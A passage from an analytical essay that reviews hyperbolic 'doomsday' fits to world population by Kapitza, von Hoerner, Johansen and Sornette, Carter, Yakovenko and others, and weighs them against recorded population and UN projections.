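The arccotangent of a number is the angle, in radians, whose cotangent is that number. Long before t0, the angle is close to zero and the population is almost exactly C / u. At t0 the angle is π/2, and in the distant future it approaches π. The population is therefore πC / (2w) at t0 and approaches a ceiling of πC / w. The cutoff changes t0 from a singularity to the date when the yearly increase peaks and the population is halfway to its ceiling.

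The population triples from a quarter of its ceiling w years before t0 to three quarters of it w years after. Kapitza identified this period with the world's demographic transition.

### Two sets of parameters

For the 1996 version, Kapitza set C at 186 billion, w at 42 years and t0 at 2007, the values that *Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?* also quotes. With these values, growth peaks in 2007 at 186 billion divided by 42², or 105 million people a year. The population that year is 6.96 billion, and the ceiling is 13.9 billion. The transition lasts from 1965, when the population is 3.5 billion, to 2049, when it is 10.4 billion.

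By 2006, Kapitza had refitted the curve to newer data, with C at 173 billion, w at 45 years and t0 at 2000. The table compares both versions of the curve with recorded population and the UN's 2024 projection.

| | 1996 version | 2006 version | Record or UN projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest growth rate | 1.7% in 1989 | 1.6% in 1981 | 2.1% in 1962 |
| Largest yearly increase | 105 million in 2007 | 85 million in 2000 | 87 million in the late 1980s |
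| Population in mid-2026 | 8.9 billion | 8.1 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Population in 2100 | 12.0 billion | 10.5 billion | 10.2 billion |
| Ceiling or peak | 13.9 billion | 12.1 billion | 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s |

After twenty years, the 2006 version underestimates total population by only about 2.5%. It also comes close to the size of the largest yearly increase, though that was already known when Kapitza chose the parameters.

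The growth rate fits much worse. *Models of the World human population growth* (Golosovsky, 2009) puts its peak at about 2.1% in 1962, which is higher than in either version and about two decades earlier than in the better one. The growth rate stopped rising and began to fall between 1950 and 1970, which is the event the cutoff is supposed to describe, but Kapitza set aside the rapid growth of those years as a short post-war episode. Golosovsky also found that the growth rate turned more sharply than expected from a gradual change of this kind.

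The curve also misses the years before that. The 2006 version gives 2.82 billion people in 1950, while Kapitza's own data show 2.56 billion. Kapitza attributed this shortfall of 260 million to the two world wars and believed the population later recovered. The wars and the 1918 influenza killed perhaps 150 million people, so the other 110 million or so would have to be births that never happened. A simpler explanation is that death rates fell unusually fast after 1945, which sped up population growth. A smooth curve fitted to both the slow period and the fast one will be too high between them.

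The theory requires population to level off, but the ceiling came from the most recent data and was particularly uncertain. Kapitza tabulated several alternative curves, including four with widths of 42, 40, 33 and 25 years. Their ceilings range from 14 to 25 billion, yet all four come within about 1% of the population in 1990. By 2000 they had begun to diverge, and those with lower ceilings were closer to the actual population. Kapitza's own estimates of the ceiling also fell, from 15 billion in 1992 to 14 billion in 1996 and 12 billion in 2006. *Scaling in Modelling Global Population Growth* gives 10 to 12 billion.

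### Information as the engine of growth

Before the transition, the yearly increase is very nearly N² / C. Kapitza noticed that the number of possible pairs in a group also grows with the square of its size. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. He concluded that growth comes from an exchange of information that links everyone on Earth.

Information suits this role because sharing it does not use it up. Kapitza described knowledge as passing from one generation to the next through a long childhood, and also spreading between people alive at the same time. He counted technology, customs, art, religion and science as information, and held that humanity had been an information society since speech began.

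Kapitza's idea resembles Kremer's loop between population and technology but leaves out a step. Korotayev and Malkov complain that Kapitza never convincingly explained why the yearly increase in population should be proportional to N². They prefer Kremer's explanation, that a larger population has both better technology and more inventors to improve it. In Kremer's version, the same equation can hold without Kapitza's worldwide network of pairs, because people don't all have to be in contact with one another.

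*The HKV method of solving of replicator equations* (2012) rejects the network because a growth rate based on pair contacts across all of humanity makes no biological sense for a large population. It proposes that humanity grew like any biological population made up of groups with different growth rates. The faster-growing groups become a larger share of the total, so overall growth speeds up even though each group's rate stays constant.

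The paper also points out that if information exchange drives population growth, television, cheap telephone calls and the internet should have accelerated it, yet growth slowed in the decades when most people became connected to one another.

Kapitza's answer, which is not in his equations, was that people had reached the limit of how much they could absorb. He writes that bringing up and educating a person now takes 20 to 30 years, which postpones childbearing "to its limits". This is the closest he comes to explaining why couples have fewer children. Longer education probably lowers fertility, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In Bangladesh, fertility fell by about half between the 1970s and 2000, even though most women had only a few years of schooling.

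Kapitza also interpreted √(C / w), which is about 67,000 people in the 1996 version, as the natural size of a cooperating group, and remarked that similar numbers occur in genetics and city planning. Golosovsky finds this paradoxical, because any such group should then grow into a civilisation of billions. In the equation, the number is simply the population at which N² / C amounts to one additional person every w years, and nothing there connects it with how people organise themselves.

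### Were resources the limit?

Kapitza argued that population growth depended on processes within humanity, a principle he called the "population imperative", and rejected the idea that shortages had slowed it. He argued that people had always found new resources or moved to new land. He observed that two or three per cent of the people in a rich country could feed the rest. India has about 30 times as many people as Argentina on a slightly larger area, which he took as a sign that the world was far from any limit. He blamed hunger and poverty on unequal distribution.

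Birth rates fell early in well-fed countries, which supports Kapitza's view, but his curve cannot prove it because a model with no term for resources will fit equally well whether or not resources mattered. Kapitza compared his curve with the logistic, whose ceiling usually represents limited resources, and found that after suitable scaling the two practically coincide during the transition. They differ mainly in the distant past, where the logistic is exponential and his curve is hyperbolic.

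### Shorter and shorter periods

Kapitza extended the hyperbola's pattern of shrinking doubling times to history in general. He divided the last 1.6 million years into eleven periods, each about 2.7 times shorter than the one before, and calculated that about 9 billion people had lived during each.

In his chronology, the earliest stone-tool cultures last a million years, the Neolithic 7,000 years, the ancient world 2,500, the Middle Ages 1,000 and the modern period 340. Kapitza adds that each period is about twice as long as the time since it ended. The Middle Ages, for example, lasted about 1,000 years and ended about 500 years ago. The last period before t0 lasts 45 years. Kapitza thought that periods could not become much shorter than a lifetime, so he expected the acceleration to end at this point.

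The regular spacing is weak evidence for the theory. Historians have far more records of recent centuries and divide them more finely, which would make periods appear to shorten even if the pace of change had been constant. The boundaries between periods are also flexible. Kapitza concedes that demographic data show no breaks there, and that his names for the periods do not always match those archaeologists use. The mathematician Ludvig Faddeev raised another doubt when Kapitza presented the theory at the Russian Academy of Sciences, remarking, as Kapitza recalls, that every generation usually believes it is exceptional.

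### Does the cutoff explain the transition?

Golosovsky calls the cutoff the "most insightful" of the empirical attempts to correct the hyperbola, and likes that it has few constants. But he finds it hard to justify because it leaves the reasons for the peak and the levelling-off unclear.

The main difficulty is w, which Kapitza interpreted as an effective human lifespan, but he states that he found its value by fitting the curve to population data from the transition itself. A value of 42 or 45 years does not match any obvious measurement. Parents are on average 25 to 30 years older than their children, and world life expectancy was already about 65 in the mid-1990s. Kapitza also kept w constant throughout human history, although life expectancy more than doubled in the last two centuries.

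In Kapitza's defence, the same w also gives a date for the start of population growth. He assumed that the earliest human population grew by at least one person every w years. Starting from zero, growth then begins about 4.4 million years ago, close to the date that anthropologists of the time gave for the separation of the human and ape lines. The match is less impressive because the result depends only weakly on w. The time is proportional to √(Cw), so doubling w increases it by only 41%. Researchers now generally place the separation at least six million years ago.

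*Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?* objects that Kapitza's theory contains no external or internal control parameters. The model leaves out families, schooling, child survival and contraception, so it cannot show what would happen if any of them changed.

Kapitza's model is harder to test than the gas laws, which he could cite as an example of laws that were useful long before anyone understood molecules. Experimenters could test the gas laws on many gases under many conditions, but the world has only one population, and it is going through this transition once. Individual countries would provide more cases, but Kapitza says the model cannot be applied directly to them.

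#### Yakovenko's straight line

Yakovenko objects to Kapitza's dates. Long before t0, the curve with a cutoff is practically the hyperbola C / u, so he expects the straight line in a plot of 1/N to reach zero at Kapitza's t0. His own line reaches zero in 2030, which matches neither of Kapitza's dates, 2007 and 2000. He thinks Kapitza missed the contradiction because Kapitza never drew that plot.

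The conflict is smaller than it seems from those dates, because the cutoff slows growth long before t0. In the 1996 version, it lowers the yearly increase by 13% in 1900 and by 35% in 1950. The plot of 1/N is therefore slightly curved, and a straight line through its values for 1800 and 1975 reaches zero around 2024 instead of 2007. The same line through the population estimates Kapitza used reaches zero around 2025. Yakovenko's date is later partly because newer estimates put the population in 1800 nearer to 1 billion than to Kapitza's 0.9 billion. Kapitza himself explains that adding the cutoff shifts the critical date from 2025 to 2000.

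Yakovenko's argument about the yearly increase in population is stronger. In Kapitza's model, the increase has to peak at t0, but it actually peaked in the late 1980s. Yakovenko points out that it was already falling by the time Kapitza moved the peak to 2000. A t0 of 2030 would make the mismatch worse, since the model would predict that the increase is still rising today. Yakovenko's own curve uses a different cutoff, which allows population to fall.

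#### A curve that cannot fall

C, u² and w² are never negative, so Kapitza's yearly increase is always positive and his population never declines. This may matter little for the rest of this century, since the 2006 version is only about 3% above the UN's projection in 2100. The two diverge later, as Kapitza's curve keeps climbing towards 12 billion.

In *On the theory of global population growth*, Kapitza (2010) describes the present as a rapid transition from explosive growth to a low level of reproduction, and warns that developed societies are "doomed" unless their fertility rises to about 2.1 children per woman. For the world's population to stay near a ceiling of 12 billion, global fertility would have to stay at replacement level indefinitely, and nothing in his theory would keep it there.

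## What dates have other fits to population produced?

Later hyperbolas fitted to world population have singularity dates from 2026 to the late 2070s. Most of the people who fitted them were physicists or astronomers who used much the same records, so their dates differ mainly because they chose different formulas and included different years.

### Von Hoerner and settlement in space

In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), Sebastian von Hoerner used the doomsday date to ask whether people could escape overcrowding by settling other planets. He was a German astrophysicist at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in West Virginia and a pioneer of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. An earlier version of the article appeared in 1972, and its calculations start from that year.

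Using three sources of population estimates for the last 2,000 years, he found that the growth rate had stayed roughly proportional to population, so he set k to exactly 1, with C at 200 billion. Dividing C by the 3.73 billion people alive in 1972 gave 54 years left, which put the singularity in 2026. On a simple hyperbola, the time left also equals one divided by the growth rate, so his growth rate of 2.0% a year would mean 50 years left and a singularity in 2022.

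He also plotted 1/N against the date, half a century before Yakovenko recommended doing so. The points from 1700 to 1970 lay close to a straight line, and he saw no sign of a slowdown. He predicted "some drastic change within the next few decades" and said people would either bring it about themselves, with great effort, or suffer it.

Emigration could not prevent it, because 200,000 people would have had to leave Earth every day just to keep its population constant. He argued that even perfect spacecraft would not solve the problem. If a civilisation grows steadily by 2% a year, the volume of the sphere it settles must grow at the same rate, so the radius grows by about 0.67% a year. At a radius of 150 light years, the edge of the sphere would have to move outwards at the speed of light. He estimated that a sphere of this size contains 30,000 habitable planets, which the growing population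 would fill in about 500 years. After that, even ships travelling at the speed of light could not open up new planets fast enough.

The 500-year figure assumes that growth stays at 2%. On von Hoerner's own hyperbola, population would reach 30,000 times its 1972 level about 16 hours before the singularity, so the extra planets would give people almost no extra time.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search*, checked his forecasts against newer data. The world had 7.5 billion people, while his curve gave about 25 billion. They changed the date of the population singularity from 2026 to "never". With slower growth, they also moved the light-speed limit from about 2500 to between 2900 and 3400. His argument about emigration has held up better than his date, because any steady growth rate above zero eventually leads to the same limit.

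### Johansen and Sornette: 2052, give or take ten years

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, began with 18 United Nations estimates for the years 0 to 1998. They first fixed the singularity date at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found that all three fits captured the acceleration. The fits with later dates matched recent population better and early population somewhat worse. When they estimated the date from the data as well, they got 2078, with k at 1.9.

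They then added waves to the curve, so that population swings above and below the hyperbola. Each wave is about 2.7 times shorter than the one before, so the waves get closer together as the singularity approaches. The best fit put the singularity in 2056, with k at 1.4, and a second solution put it in 2079.

Adding the waves reduced the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size, but the new formula has seven adjustable constants, and Johansen and Sornette had at most 19 data points. They argued that only the date, the exponent and the frequency of the waves matter physically, although the fitting procedure still adjusts all seven constants. They acknowledged that the population figures for past centuries came from statistical models, which could themselves have introduced waves.

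To see how stable the date was, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the data. Leaving out the oldest estimates changed it by only a few years. Changing the last year of data had a much larger effect:

| Last year of data | Singularity date | k | Years from last data to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 1.20 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 1.25 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 1.24 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 1.39 | 58 |
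| 1999 | 2062 | 1.46 | 62 |

Adding about 30 years of data moved the predicted singularity 28 years later, so it stayed roughly 60 years away. The published date, 2052 ± 10, covers all but one of the eight versions, the one that ends in 1970. The ten-year margin therefore does not show that the predicted date moved steadily later as data were added.

Yakovenko quotes three exponents from this article, 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, but Johansen and Sornette's table gives them for a world stock market index. They correspond to assumed dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 (the table misprints the last date as 2050). The table lists no exponents for population, so Yakovenko's citation can't support his claim that population is close to a simple hyperbola, although the population fits do show k rising with the date.

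Johansen and Sornette knew that the growth rate had peaked around 1970 and took this as a sign that the world was already entering a new regime. They argued that real systems always round off a mathematical singularity, just as friction suddenly stops a spinning coin that is wobbling faster and faster, and that the 80 years between the peak and their predicted date were only 4% of the period they had studied. This makes the date very hard to test, because they could count almost any slowdown as part of the rounding. Without rounding, their best curve gives roughly 14 billion people in 2026.

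### Carter's longer time scale

In *Hominid evolution*, Brandon Carter, an astrophysicist at the Paris Observatory, fitted a simple hyperbola to UN population figures for 1750 to 2000. He got a C of 240 billion and a singularity around 2040. Because he treated population as a pure number, he called C a time scale of 240 billion years. His curve gives 1 billion people in 1800, 3 billion in 1960 and 6 billion in 2000, all close to the actual figures.

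He wrote that a significant deviation from the hyperbola had "not yet become clearly observable". That was already doubtful when he finished the final version in June 2011, because his curve gives about 8.4 billion people for that year and the actual population was about 7 billion. His data stopped in 2000, shortly before population dropped below the curve, so the fit looked better than it would have with ten more years of data.

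Carter also tried to explain the size of C. He multiplied the information in the human genome, about 10 billion bits, by a generation of 20 years and got 200 billion years. He reasoned that genetic evolution had limited the growth of human brains until ideas began to improve faster than genes, and that the pace at that point set the time scale for the growth of technology. Even if he is right, an order-of-magnitude estimate is too rough to fix the date. With the population of 2000, a C of 100 billion would put the date about 16 years later, and a C of 1,000 billion would put it about 160 years later.

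At the end of the article, he replaced the singularity with a peak:

N = C / √(u² + w²)

Far from t0, this curve is almost the same as the simple hyperbola. The population reaches a maximum of C / w at t0, then falls along a mirror image of its rise. Carter set w at 27 years, about one generation, and put the peak around 2035. These values imply a maximum of 8.9 billion. They give 8.5 billion for mid-2026, about 2% above the actual figure, but the curve is about 12% too low in 2000.

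Carter suggested this path as a possible target for public policy, but thought that growth was more likely to end in a catastrophe. He favoured a decline because of the anthropic principle, which here means that people alive now should not assume they are unusually early among all the humans who will ever live. He estimated that humans have lived about 2.4 trillion person-years so far, a total that a steady population of 10 billion would match in 240 years. This argument is about how many people will ever live, and it does not help to date the peak.

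### Yakovenko's peak in 2030

Yakovenko used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023, with World Bank figures from 1960 onwards. He described growth before and after 1693 with one equation but different constants:

dN/dt = N / T + N² / C

The first term is exponential growth, and the second is hyperbolic. The first term dominates when the population is small, and with T at 2,800 years, growth is then about 0.036% a year. The two terms are equal when N is C / T, or 390 million people, which his curve reaches in 1191. The hyperbolic term is larger after that, but C is so large, at about 1,090 billion, that growth stays slow and the singularity is more than a thousand years away.

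Around 1693, C drops to 263 billion, which roughly quadruples the hyperbolic part of the yearly increase and brings the singularity forward to 2030. If growth had continued on the earlier curve, the world would have about 0.8 billion people today.

For the years after 2000, he used the same kind of cutoff as Carter, whom he does not cite, with w set to 32 years. The cutoff applies to the population itself, while Kapitza's applies to the yearly increase. Population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls back to its 1998 level of 5.82 billion by 2062. With his constants, it would be about 3.6 billion in 2100 and eventually settle at 443 million.

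He also derived this curve by treating population as the length of an arrow that can turn as well as grow, represented by a complex number. The arrow's angle follows Kapitza's arccotangent curve, and population falls once the angle passes 90 degrees. Yakovenko tentatively linked the angle to carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but fitting the carbon dioxide data requires a width of 40 years instead of 32. The derivation produces the formula but doesn't explain why couples would have fewer children as the angle increases.

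#### Has population already passed the peak?

World population has probably already exceeded the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion. The World Bank series that Yakovenko fitted ended at 8.062 billion in 2023, and growth of about 70 million people a year would have taken it past the maximum around the end of 2025. The UN's slightly higher figures pass it in mid-2025 and reach 8.30 billion in mid-2026. All the figures after 2023 are projections, and the excess is less than 1%, which is probably within the error of any world total. Yakovenko warned against expecting detailed accuracy, so this small excess alone would be only weak evidence against his prediction.

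The growth rate is a bigger problem. His curve gives about 0.34% a year for mid-2026, but the UN's figure is 0.83%. There are about twice as many births as deaths, and that gap would have to close within four years for population to peak in 2030. The curve's growth rate also peaks too late, at about 1.6% in 1998, more than thirty years after the actual peak of about 2.1%.

The UN's projected peak is more than fifty years later than Yakovenko's and two billion people higher. He notes that the UN's low scenarios are roughly compatible with his date and says a delay of a decade or two would not change his main findings. Such a delay may not affect his claim that hyperbolic growth has ended, but a peak in 2050 would contradict his formula, which ties the peak to the singularity date of the earlier hyperbola.

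He interprets the width of the peak, 2w (64 years), as a human lifespan. Kapitza had matched w itself to a lifespan, and Carter had matched w to a generation. With this many options, nearly any fitted width would match some stage of human life.

### Two laws, before and after 1966

In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (November 2025), Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska examined the growth rate instead of the population. Under the 1960 formula, one divided by the growth rate is u / k. Plotted against the date, this is a straight line. Its slope gives the exponent k, and the point where it reaches zero gives the date of the singularity.

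Growth rates are harder to measure than populations. If two population estimates ten years apart each have an error of 1%, and the population grew by 10% between them, the error in the growth rate is about 14%. To reduce this noise, Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues combined estimates from many sources, rejected those that looked badly wrong, and smoothed the rest into 206 values from 10,000 BCE to 2024. The smoothing may be part of the reason their lines look so neat.

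They found that a hyperbola with a singularity in 2026 describes population from about 1680 to 1966, although the early part is irregular and the line becomes nearly straight only after 1790. From 1966 onwards, they fitted a different law, in which population is proportional to (t − 1919)^1.1. Because the exponent is close to 1, population grows by a similar number of people every year, while the growth rate falls.

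Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues call this "reversed criticality", because the formula's special date is in the past instead of the future. They note that the First World War ended the year before, in 1918, but concede that the 1919 date may be accidental. I think it probably is, because it comes from extending a line fitted to growth after 1966 back almost half a century.

Their second law is already becoming less accurate. For 2026 it gives growth of about 1.03%, or 85 million people, while the UN figures imply about 69 million. It also has no peak. If population followed it from now on, there would be nearly 15 billion people in 2100.

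### Why the dates move

The four curves in the table all pass through 1 billion people in 1804 and 4 billion in 1974, the dates Johansen and Sornette give for those totals. A curve with a later singularity date must have a larger k to pass through both points.

| Assumed singularity | k | Population in 1927 (billions) | Population in 2000 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.99 | 2.18 | 7.4 |
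| 2040 | 1.09 | 2.23 | 6.9 |
| 2050 | 1.18 | 2.27 | 6.6 |
| 2060 | 1.27 | 2.30 | 6.3 |
| Actual | – | 2.0 | 6.2 |

The singularity dates span thirty years, but in 1927 the curves differ by only about 5%, less than the typical error in the 1960 fit. By 2000 the difference is much larger, and the curve with the latest date comes closest to the actual population. If both constants are fitted to the data, they will therefore rise as population growth slows. This happened in Johansen and Sornette's fit, so their k reflects the effects of falling birth rates.

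Fixing k at 1 removes this freedom, but the date then depends on which years the fit covers. In the extreme case, the fit uses only the current growth rate. The 2.0% rate of 1972 gives a singularity in 2022, the 1.3% of 2000 gives 2077, and today's 0.83% gives 2146. When the fit covers several centuries, the date changes more slowly because it also depends on the older figures. Yakovenko's two dates, 3130 for the years before 1693 and 2030 for those after, show how much the starting year can matter too.

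A cutoff adds another constant and, as in Kapitza's model, makes the date earlier. When Carter added a cutoff, his date moved from 2040 to 2035. Yakovenko found that a singularity in 2040 or 2050 could fit the data up to 2000, but with either date, no value of w made his formula fit the years after 2000.

The form of the cutoff also determines what happens after t0, where there are no data to check it. For 2100, Kapitza's 2006 curve gives 10.5 billion people and Yakovenko's gives about 3.6 billion. Yakovenko's curve falls as fast as it rose only because his formula is symmetrical, and the formula uses no evidence about future births.

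The last table compares the forecasts with the population in 2026, about 8.3 billion.

| Source | Data | Formula | Date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hoerner | Year 0 to about 1970 | Simple hyperbola | Singularity in 2026 | Date reached without a singularity |
| Johansen and Sornette | Year 0 to 1999 | Hyperbola with a free exponent and waves | Singularity in 2052 ± 10 | Best curve gives roughly 14 billion for 2026 |
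| *Hominid evolution* | 1750 to 2000 | Simple hyperbola | Singularity around 2040 | Curve gives about 18 billion for 2026 |
| *Hominid evolution* | 1750 to 2000 | Hyperbola with a cutoff, w = 27 years | Peak around 2035 | Curve gives 8.5 billion for 2026 |
| Yakovenko | 10,000 BCE to 2023 | Separate curves before and after 1693, then a cutoff with w = 32 years | Peak in 2030 | Population probably above the predicted maximum and still growing |
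| Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues | 10,000 BCE to 2024 | Hyperbola until 1966, then a nearly straight line | Singularity in 2026 for the hyperbola, none for the later law | Later law gives 1.03% growth for 2026, against 0.83% in the UN figures |

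## Can a fitted singularity date serve as a timing signal?

These forecasts give precise dates, but readers have disagreed about what the dates mean. A singularity date could be the date of an event, the latest date by which the trend must break, the centre of a transition, or a constant with no meaning outside the fit. World population growth has now slowed enough to test each reading.

### Four meanings of the date

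The fitted date, 13 November 2026, was wrong as a prediction of an event. World population grew by about 190,000 that day, roughly as much as on the days before and after.

Rocha treats the date as closer to a deadline. In his account, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population within bounds, so something had to slow growth before 2026. The growth rate did fall below the formula's in the mid-1970s, and total population fell below the curve in 1994, some 50 and 30 years before the deadline. But no population can become infinite, so growth would have had to slow before any singularity date. The deadline also depends on which curve is fitted. Johansen and Sornette's fits to slightly different data gave dates from 2034 to 2079.

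Kapitza and Yakovenko treat the date as the centre of a transition, but that centre could be marked in several ways. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, the yearly increase peaked in the late 1980s, and the UN expects total population to peak in the mid-2080s. The date forecast in 1960 is not close to any of these, and it is almost forty years later than the peak of the yearly increase, which Kapitza uses as the marker. It does fall near the midpoint between the peak of the growth rate and the projected peak of population, but other choices of start and end would move the midpoint by decades.

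Some modellers claim only that their models fit the data. The physicists Alessio Zaccone and Kostya Trachenko recently revisited the doomsday scenario with their own model. Gizmodo covered it under the headline *The global population could crash by 2064, new model suggests*, but Zaccone says in the article that the result is "not a forecast".

Very different dates can appear to fit, which is a good argument for this modest reading. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* has an interactive graph of the 1960 formula and suggests trying a singularity in 2100 with k at 1.17, which it calls a "reasonably nice fit". That curve's growth rate in 1960 is 0.84%, less than half the actual 2.0%, but the difference is hard to see on a graph covering two thousand years.

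The 1960 curve had some predictive value. From 1960 to 2000 it stayed within about an eighth of the actual population, which would be unlikely if the fitted constant were meaningless. It is harder to say whether anyone watching population totals could have foreseen the break from the curve.

### How late does a bend become visible?

Suppose population follows Kapitza's curve, which has a cutoff, while an analyst compares it with a simple hyperbola that has the same C and t0. Dividing Kapitza's formula by C / u gives the ratio of the two:

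population / hyperbola = x arctan(1/x), where x = u / w

Here x is the time left until t0, in transition widths. The ratio is about 0.97 at x = 3, 0.93 at x = 2 and 0.79 at x = 1. The table shows how far the population, its growth rate and its yearly increase fall short of the hyperbola's values. The years in the table are for Kapitza's 2006 version, where w is 45 years and t0 is 2000.

| Widths left | Year | Shortfall in population | Shortfall in growth rate | Shortfall in yearly increase |
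|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1775 | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 1865 | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| 2 | 1910 | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| 1 | 1955 | 21% | 36% | 50% |

Population estimates in the 1960 fit typically differed from the curve by 7%. With that much scatter, a single estimate can't reveal the bend until about two widths before t0, which is 90 years in this version. Several estimates together, or better data, could reveal it somewhat earlier. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) notes that the UN and US Census Bureau figures for the world's population in 2023 differed by only about 0.8%.

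In practice, the analyst has to estimate C and t0 from the same data. This hides the bend for much longer, because a later fitted singularity date can account for most of the slowdown.

A small refit illustrates the problem, using exact values from Kapitza's 2006 curve in place of real population data. The values are for the years 0, 500, 1000, 1500, 1700, 1800, 1850 and 1900, and later rows of the table add 1950, 1975 and 2000. The simple hyperbola for each row is the least-squares fit to those values, based on percentage differences. The true centre of the transition is 2000 in every row.

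| Last year of data | Fitted singularity date | Population in that year, compared with the fit | Growth rate in that year, compared with the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 2006 | 1% below | 6% below |
| 1950 | 2011 | 3% below | 17% below |
| 1975 | 2017 | 6% below | 34% below |
| 2000 | 2027 | 16% below | 62% below |

In 1975, just over half a width before the centre of the transition, the population is 41% below the original hyperbola. But the refitted hyperbola is within 6% of every estimate, so ordinary errors in historical data would easily hide the difference. The typical difference doesn't exceed 7% until 2000, the centre of the transition. By then the fitted date has moved 21 years later, and it matches the 1960 forecast only by coincidence. Letting k vary as well would hide the slowdown from hyperbolic growth even longer, as Johansen and Sornette's rising exponents suggest.

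Plotting 1/N can also hide a slowdown, because it squeezes the most recent populations together near zero. Yakovenko dates the slowdown to the years after 2000, when his points leave the straight line on such a plot. But the hyperbola he fitted gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, nearly 40% more than were alive. With population in billions, that gap is the difference between 0.12 and 0.16 on the plot, where the population of 1800 is at 1.

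### Why growth rates give an earlier warning

Total population is the sum of all past growth, so a slowdown affects it only gradually. If growth halves from 2% a year to 1%, the total after five years is only about 5% smaller than it would have been. The refit shows the same effect in 1975, when the total is 6% below the fitted curve and the growth rate is 34% below the curve's growth rate.

For world population, the growth rate gave about twenty years' warning before the total fell below the curve.

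This early warning depends on accurate population totals, because small errors in them become large errors in the growth rate. When population grows by 20% in a decade, errors of 1% in each total make the growth rate uncertain by about 8%, which is accurate enough to detect a shortfall of 34%. With errors of 7% in each total, the uncertainty would be over 50%, which is why we can't infer much from growth rates for the Middle Ages. Using registered births and deaths avoids subtracting one total from another, but few countries kept such records before the nineteenth century.

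### Why a long record helps so little

The oldest estimates in the two thousand years of data add little support for a forecast 66 years ahead, because on a hyperbola they barely depend on the singularity date. Moving the date from 2027 to 2037 without changing C lowers the calculated population by 0.5% in year 0, 2% in 1500, 7% in 1900 and 13% in 1960. A 7% error in the estimate for year 0 has the same effect as moving the date by about 140 years.

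The old estimates contain even less information about the cutoff. A cutoff width of 45 years lowers the model's population for year 0 by about 0.02%. Ancient records can help show that growth accelerated over millennia, but they can't show whether it will keep accelerating for another fifty years. That depends on conditions that may never have mattered much before, such as how many children couples want.

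### The slowest necessary step

Like Kapitza, Yakovenko expects population growth to stop following the hyperbola when the time left before the singularity date is comparable to a human lifetime. He compares this with turbulence, in which large eddies break up into smaller ones that behave in much the same way, until they are so small that the fluid's viscosity smooths out the motion.

The argument doesn't depend on physics. For example, each doubling of a population might require better farming to spread, which takes 40 years at first, and then a new generation to grow up, which takes 20. If the first step takes half as long each time, successive doublings take 60, 40, 30, 25 and 22.5 years. Growth looks hyperbolic for a while, but no doubling can take less than 20 years, so growth settles to a nearly constant rate and never reaches a singularity.

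The nine months of pregnancy set such a limit, but a very distant one. The birth rate of the early 1960s could not have kept population on the curve beyond 1999, even if nobody had died. Anyone who took the date as a deadline could therefore have moved it more than twenty-five years earlier without predicting any fall in birth rates.

### What the curve got right

One argument for treating the date as a signal is that it gave a more urgent warning than an exponential forecast. At a steady 2% a year, the population of 1960 would have needed more than 500 years to reach one person per square metre of land, so an exponential forecast gave nobody alive at the time a reason to expect a change. The hyperbola implied that the acceleration had to stop within about 67 years, and it did. This was useful to anyone who had noticed that the growth rate kept rising with population, although it did not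 indicate what would stop the acceleration or what would follow.

Defenders of the formula also argue that it outperformed professional forecasters. On the predicted doomsday, the Israeli science writer Avi Blizovsky wrote in a Hebrew article, *יום הדין שלא הגיע* ("The doomsday that didn't come", 2026), that the equation had for decades predicted the future better than most demographers. We can check this against the UN's own earlier projections. The projections in the table come from the UN's 1963 assessment of world population and its *World Population Totals for 1980*, which lists the central projection of each revision. All figures are in billions, and the formula's figures are for the start of the year.

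| | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN 1951, medium | – | 3.28 | – | – |
| UN 1954, medium | – | 3.63 | – | – |
| UN 1957, medium | 3.48 | 4.22 | 5.14 | 6.28 |
| UN 1957, high | 3.50 | 4.28 | 5.36 | 6.90 |
| 1960 formula | 3.28 | 3.97 | 5.03 | 6.88 |
| UN 1963, medium | 3.59 | 4.33 | 5.19 | 6.13 |
| Actual | 3.7 | 4.44 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

The formula was clearly more accurate than the first two UN projections. For 1980, the 1951 projection was 26% too low, the 1954 projection 18% and the formula 11%. But the UN's medium projection of 1957, published before the doomsday article, was closer than the formula in all four years. Von Foerster and colleagues cited the UN bulletin that contained the 1951 projection but did not cite the 1957 study.

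The early UN projections were also easy to beat. Keilman (1998) reviews studies that found especially large growth-rate errors in UN forecasts made in the early 1950s. The 1951 projection started from a 1950 population that was more than 100 million too low, mainly because demographers had underestimated China's population. Even its high variant projected growth of only 13.5% in the 1950s, compared with an actual figure of about 19%.

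The formula also underestimated growth in that decade, putting it at about 15%. Its estimate for 1980 was closer because its growth rate kept rising, which partly made up for the low start. By 2000 the rising rate had made its estimate 11% too high.

The 1957 study's high variant already included accelerating growth, from 20% in the 1960s to 29% in the 1990s, and its total for 2000 is almost identical to the formula's. The demographers treated continued acceleration as the upper end of a range, which was the better judgement for 2000.

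The difference is largest for more distant dates. In a footnote to the 1963 assessment, the United Nations calculated that if growth tapered off and stopped by the middle of the twenty-first century, there would be between 7 and 11 billion people in 2050, with a middle figure of 9 billion. It warned that the significance of such calculations was "dubious". Current projections for 2050 are between 9 and 10 billion, while the formula has no finite value for that year.

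Later UN projections were much more accurate. Our World in Data compared the revisions from 1968 onwards with later estimates of world population between 1970 and 2020. Most were within 1% to 2%, and none was off by more than 5%, although errors for individual regions were often larger and partly cancelled out in the global total.

### Checks for any dated singularity forecast

The population record suggests four checks, and most of them need little more than a calculator.

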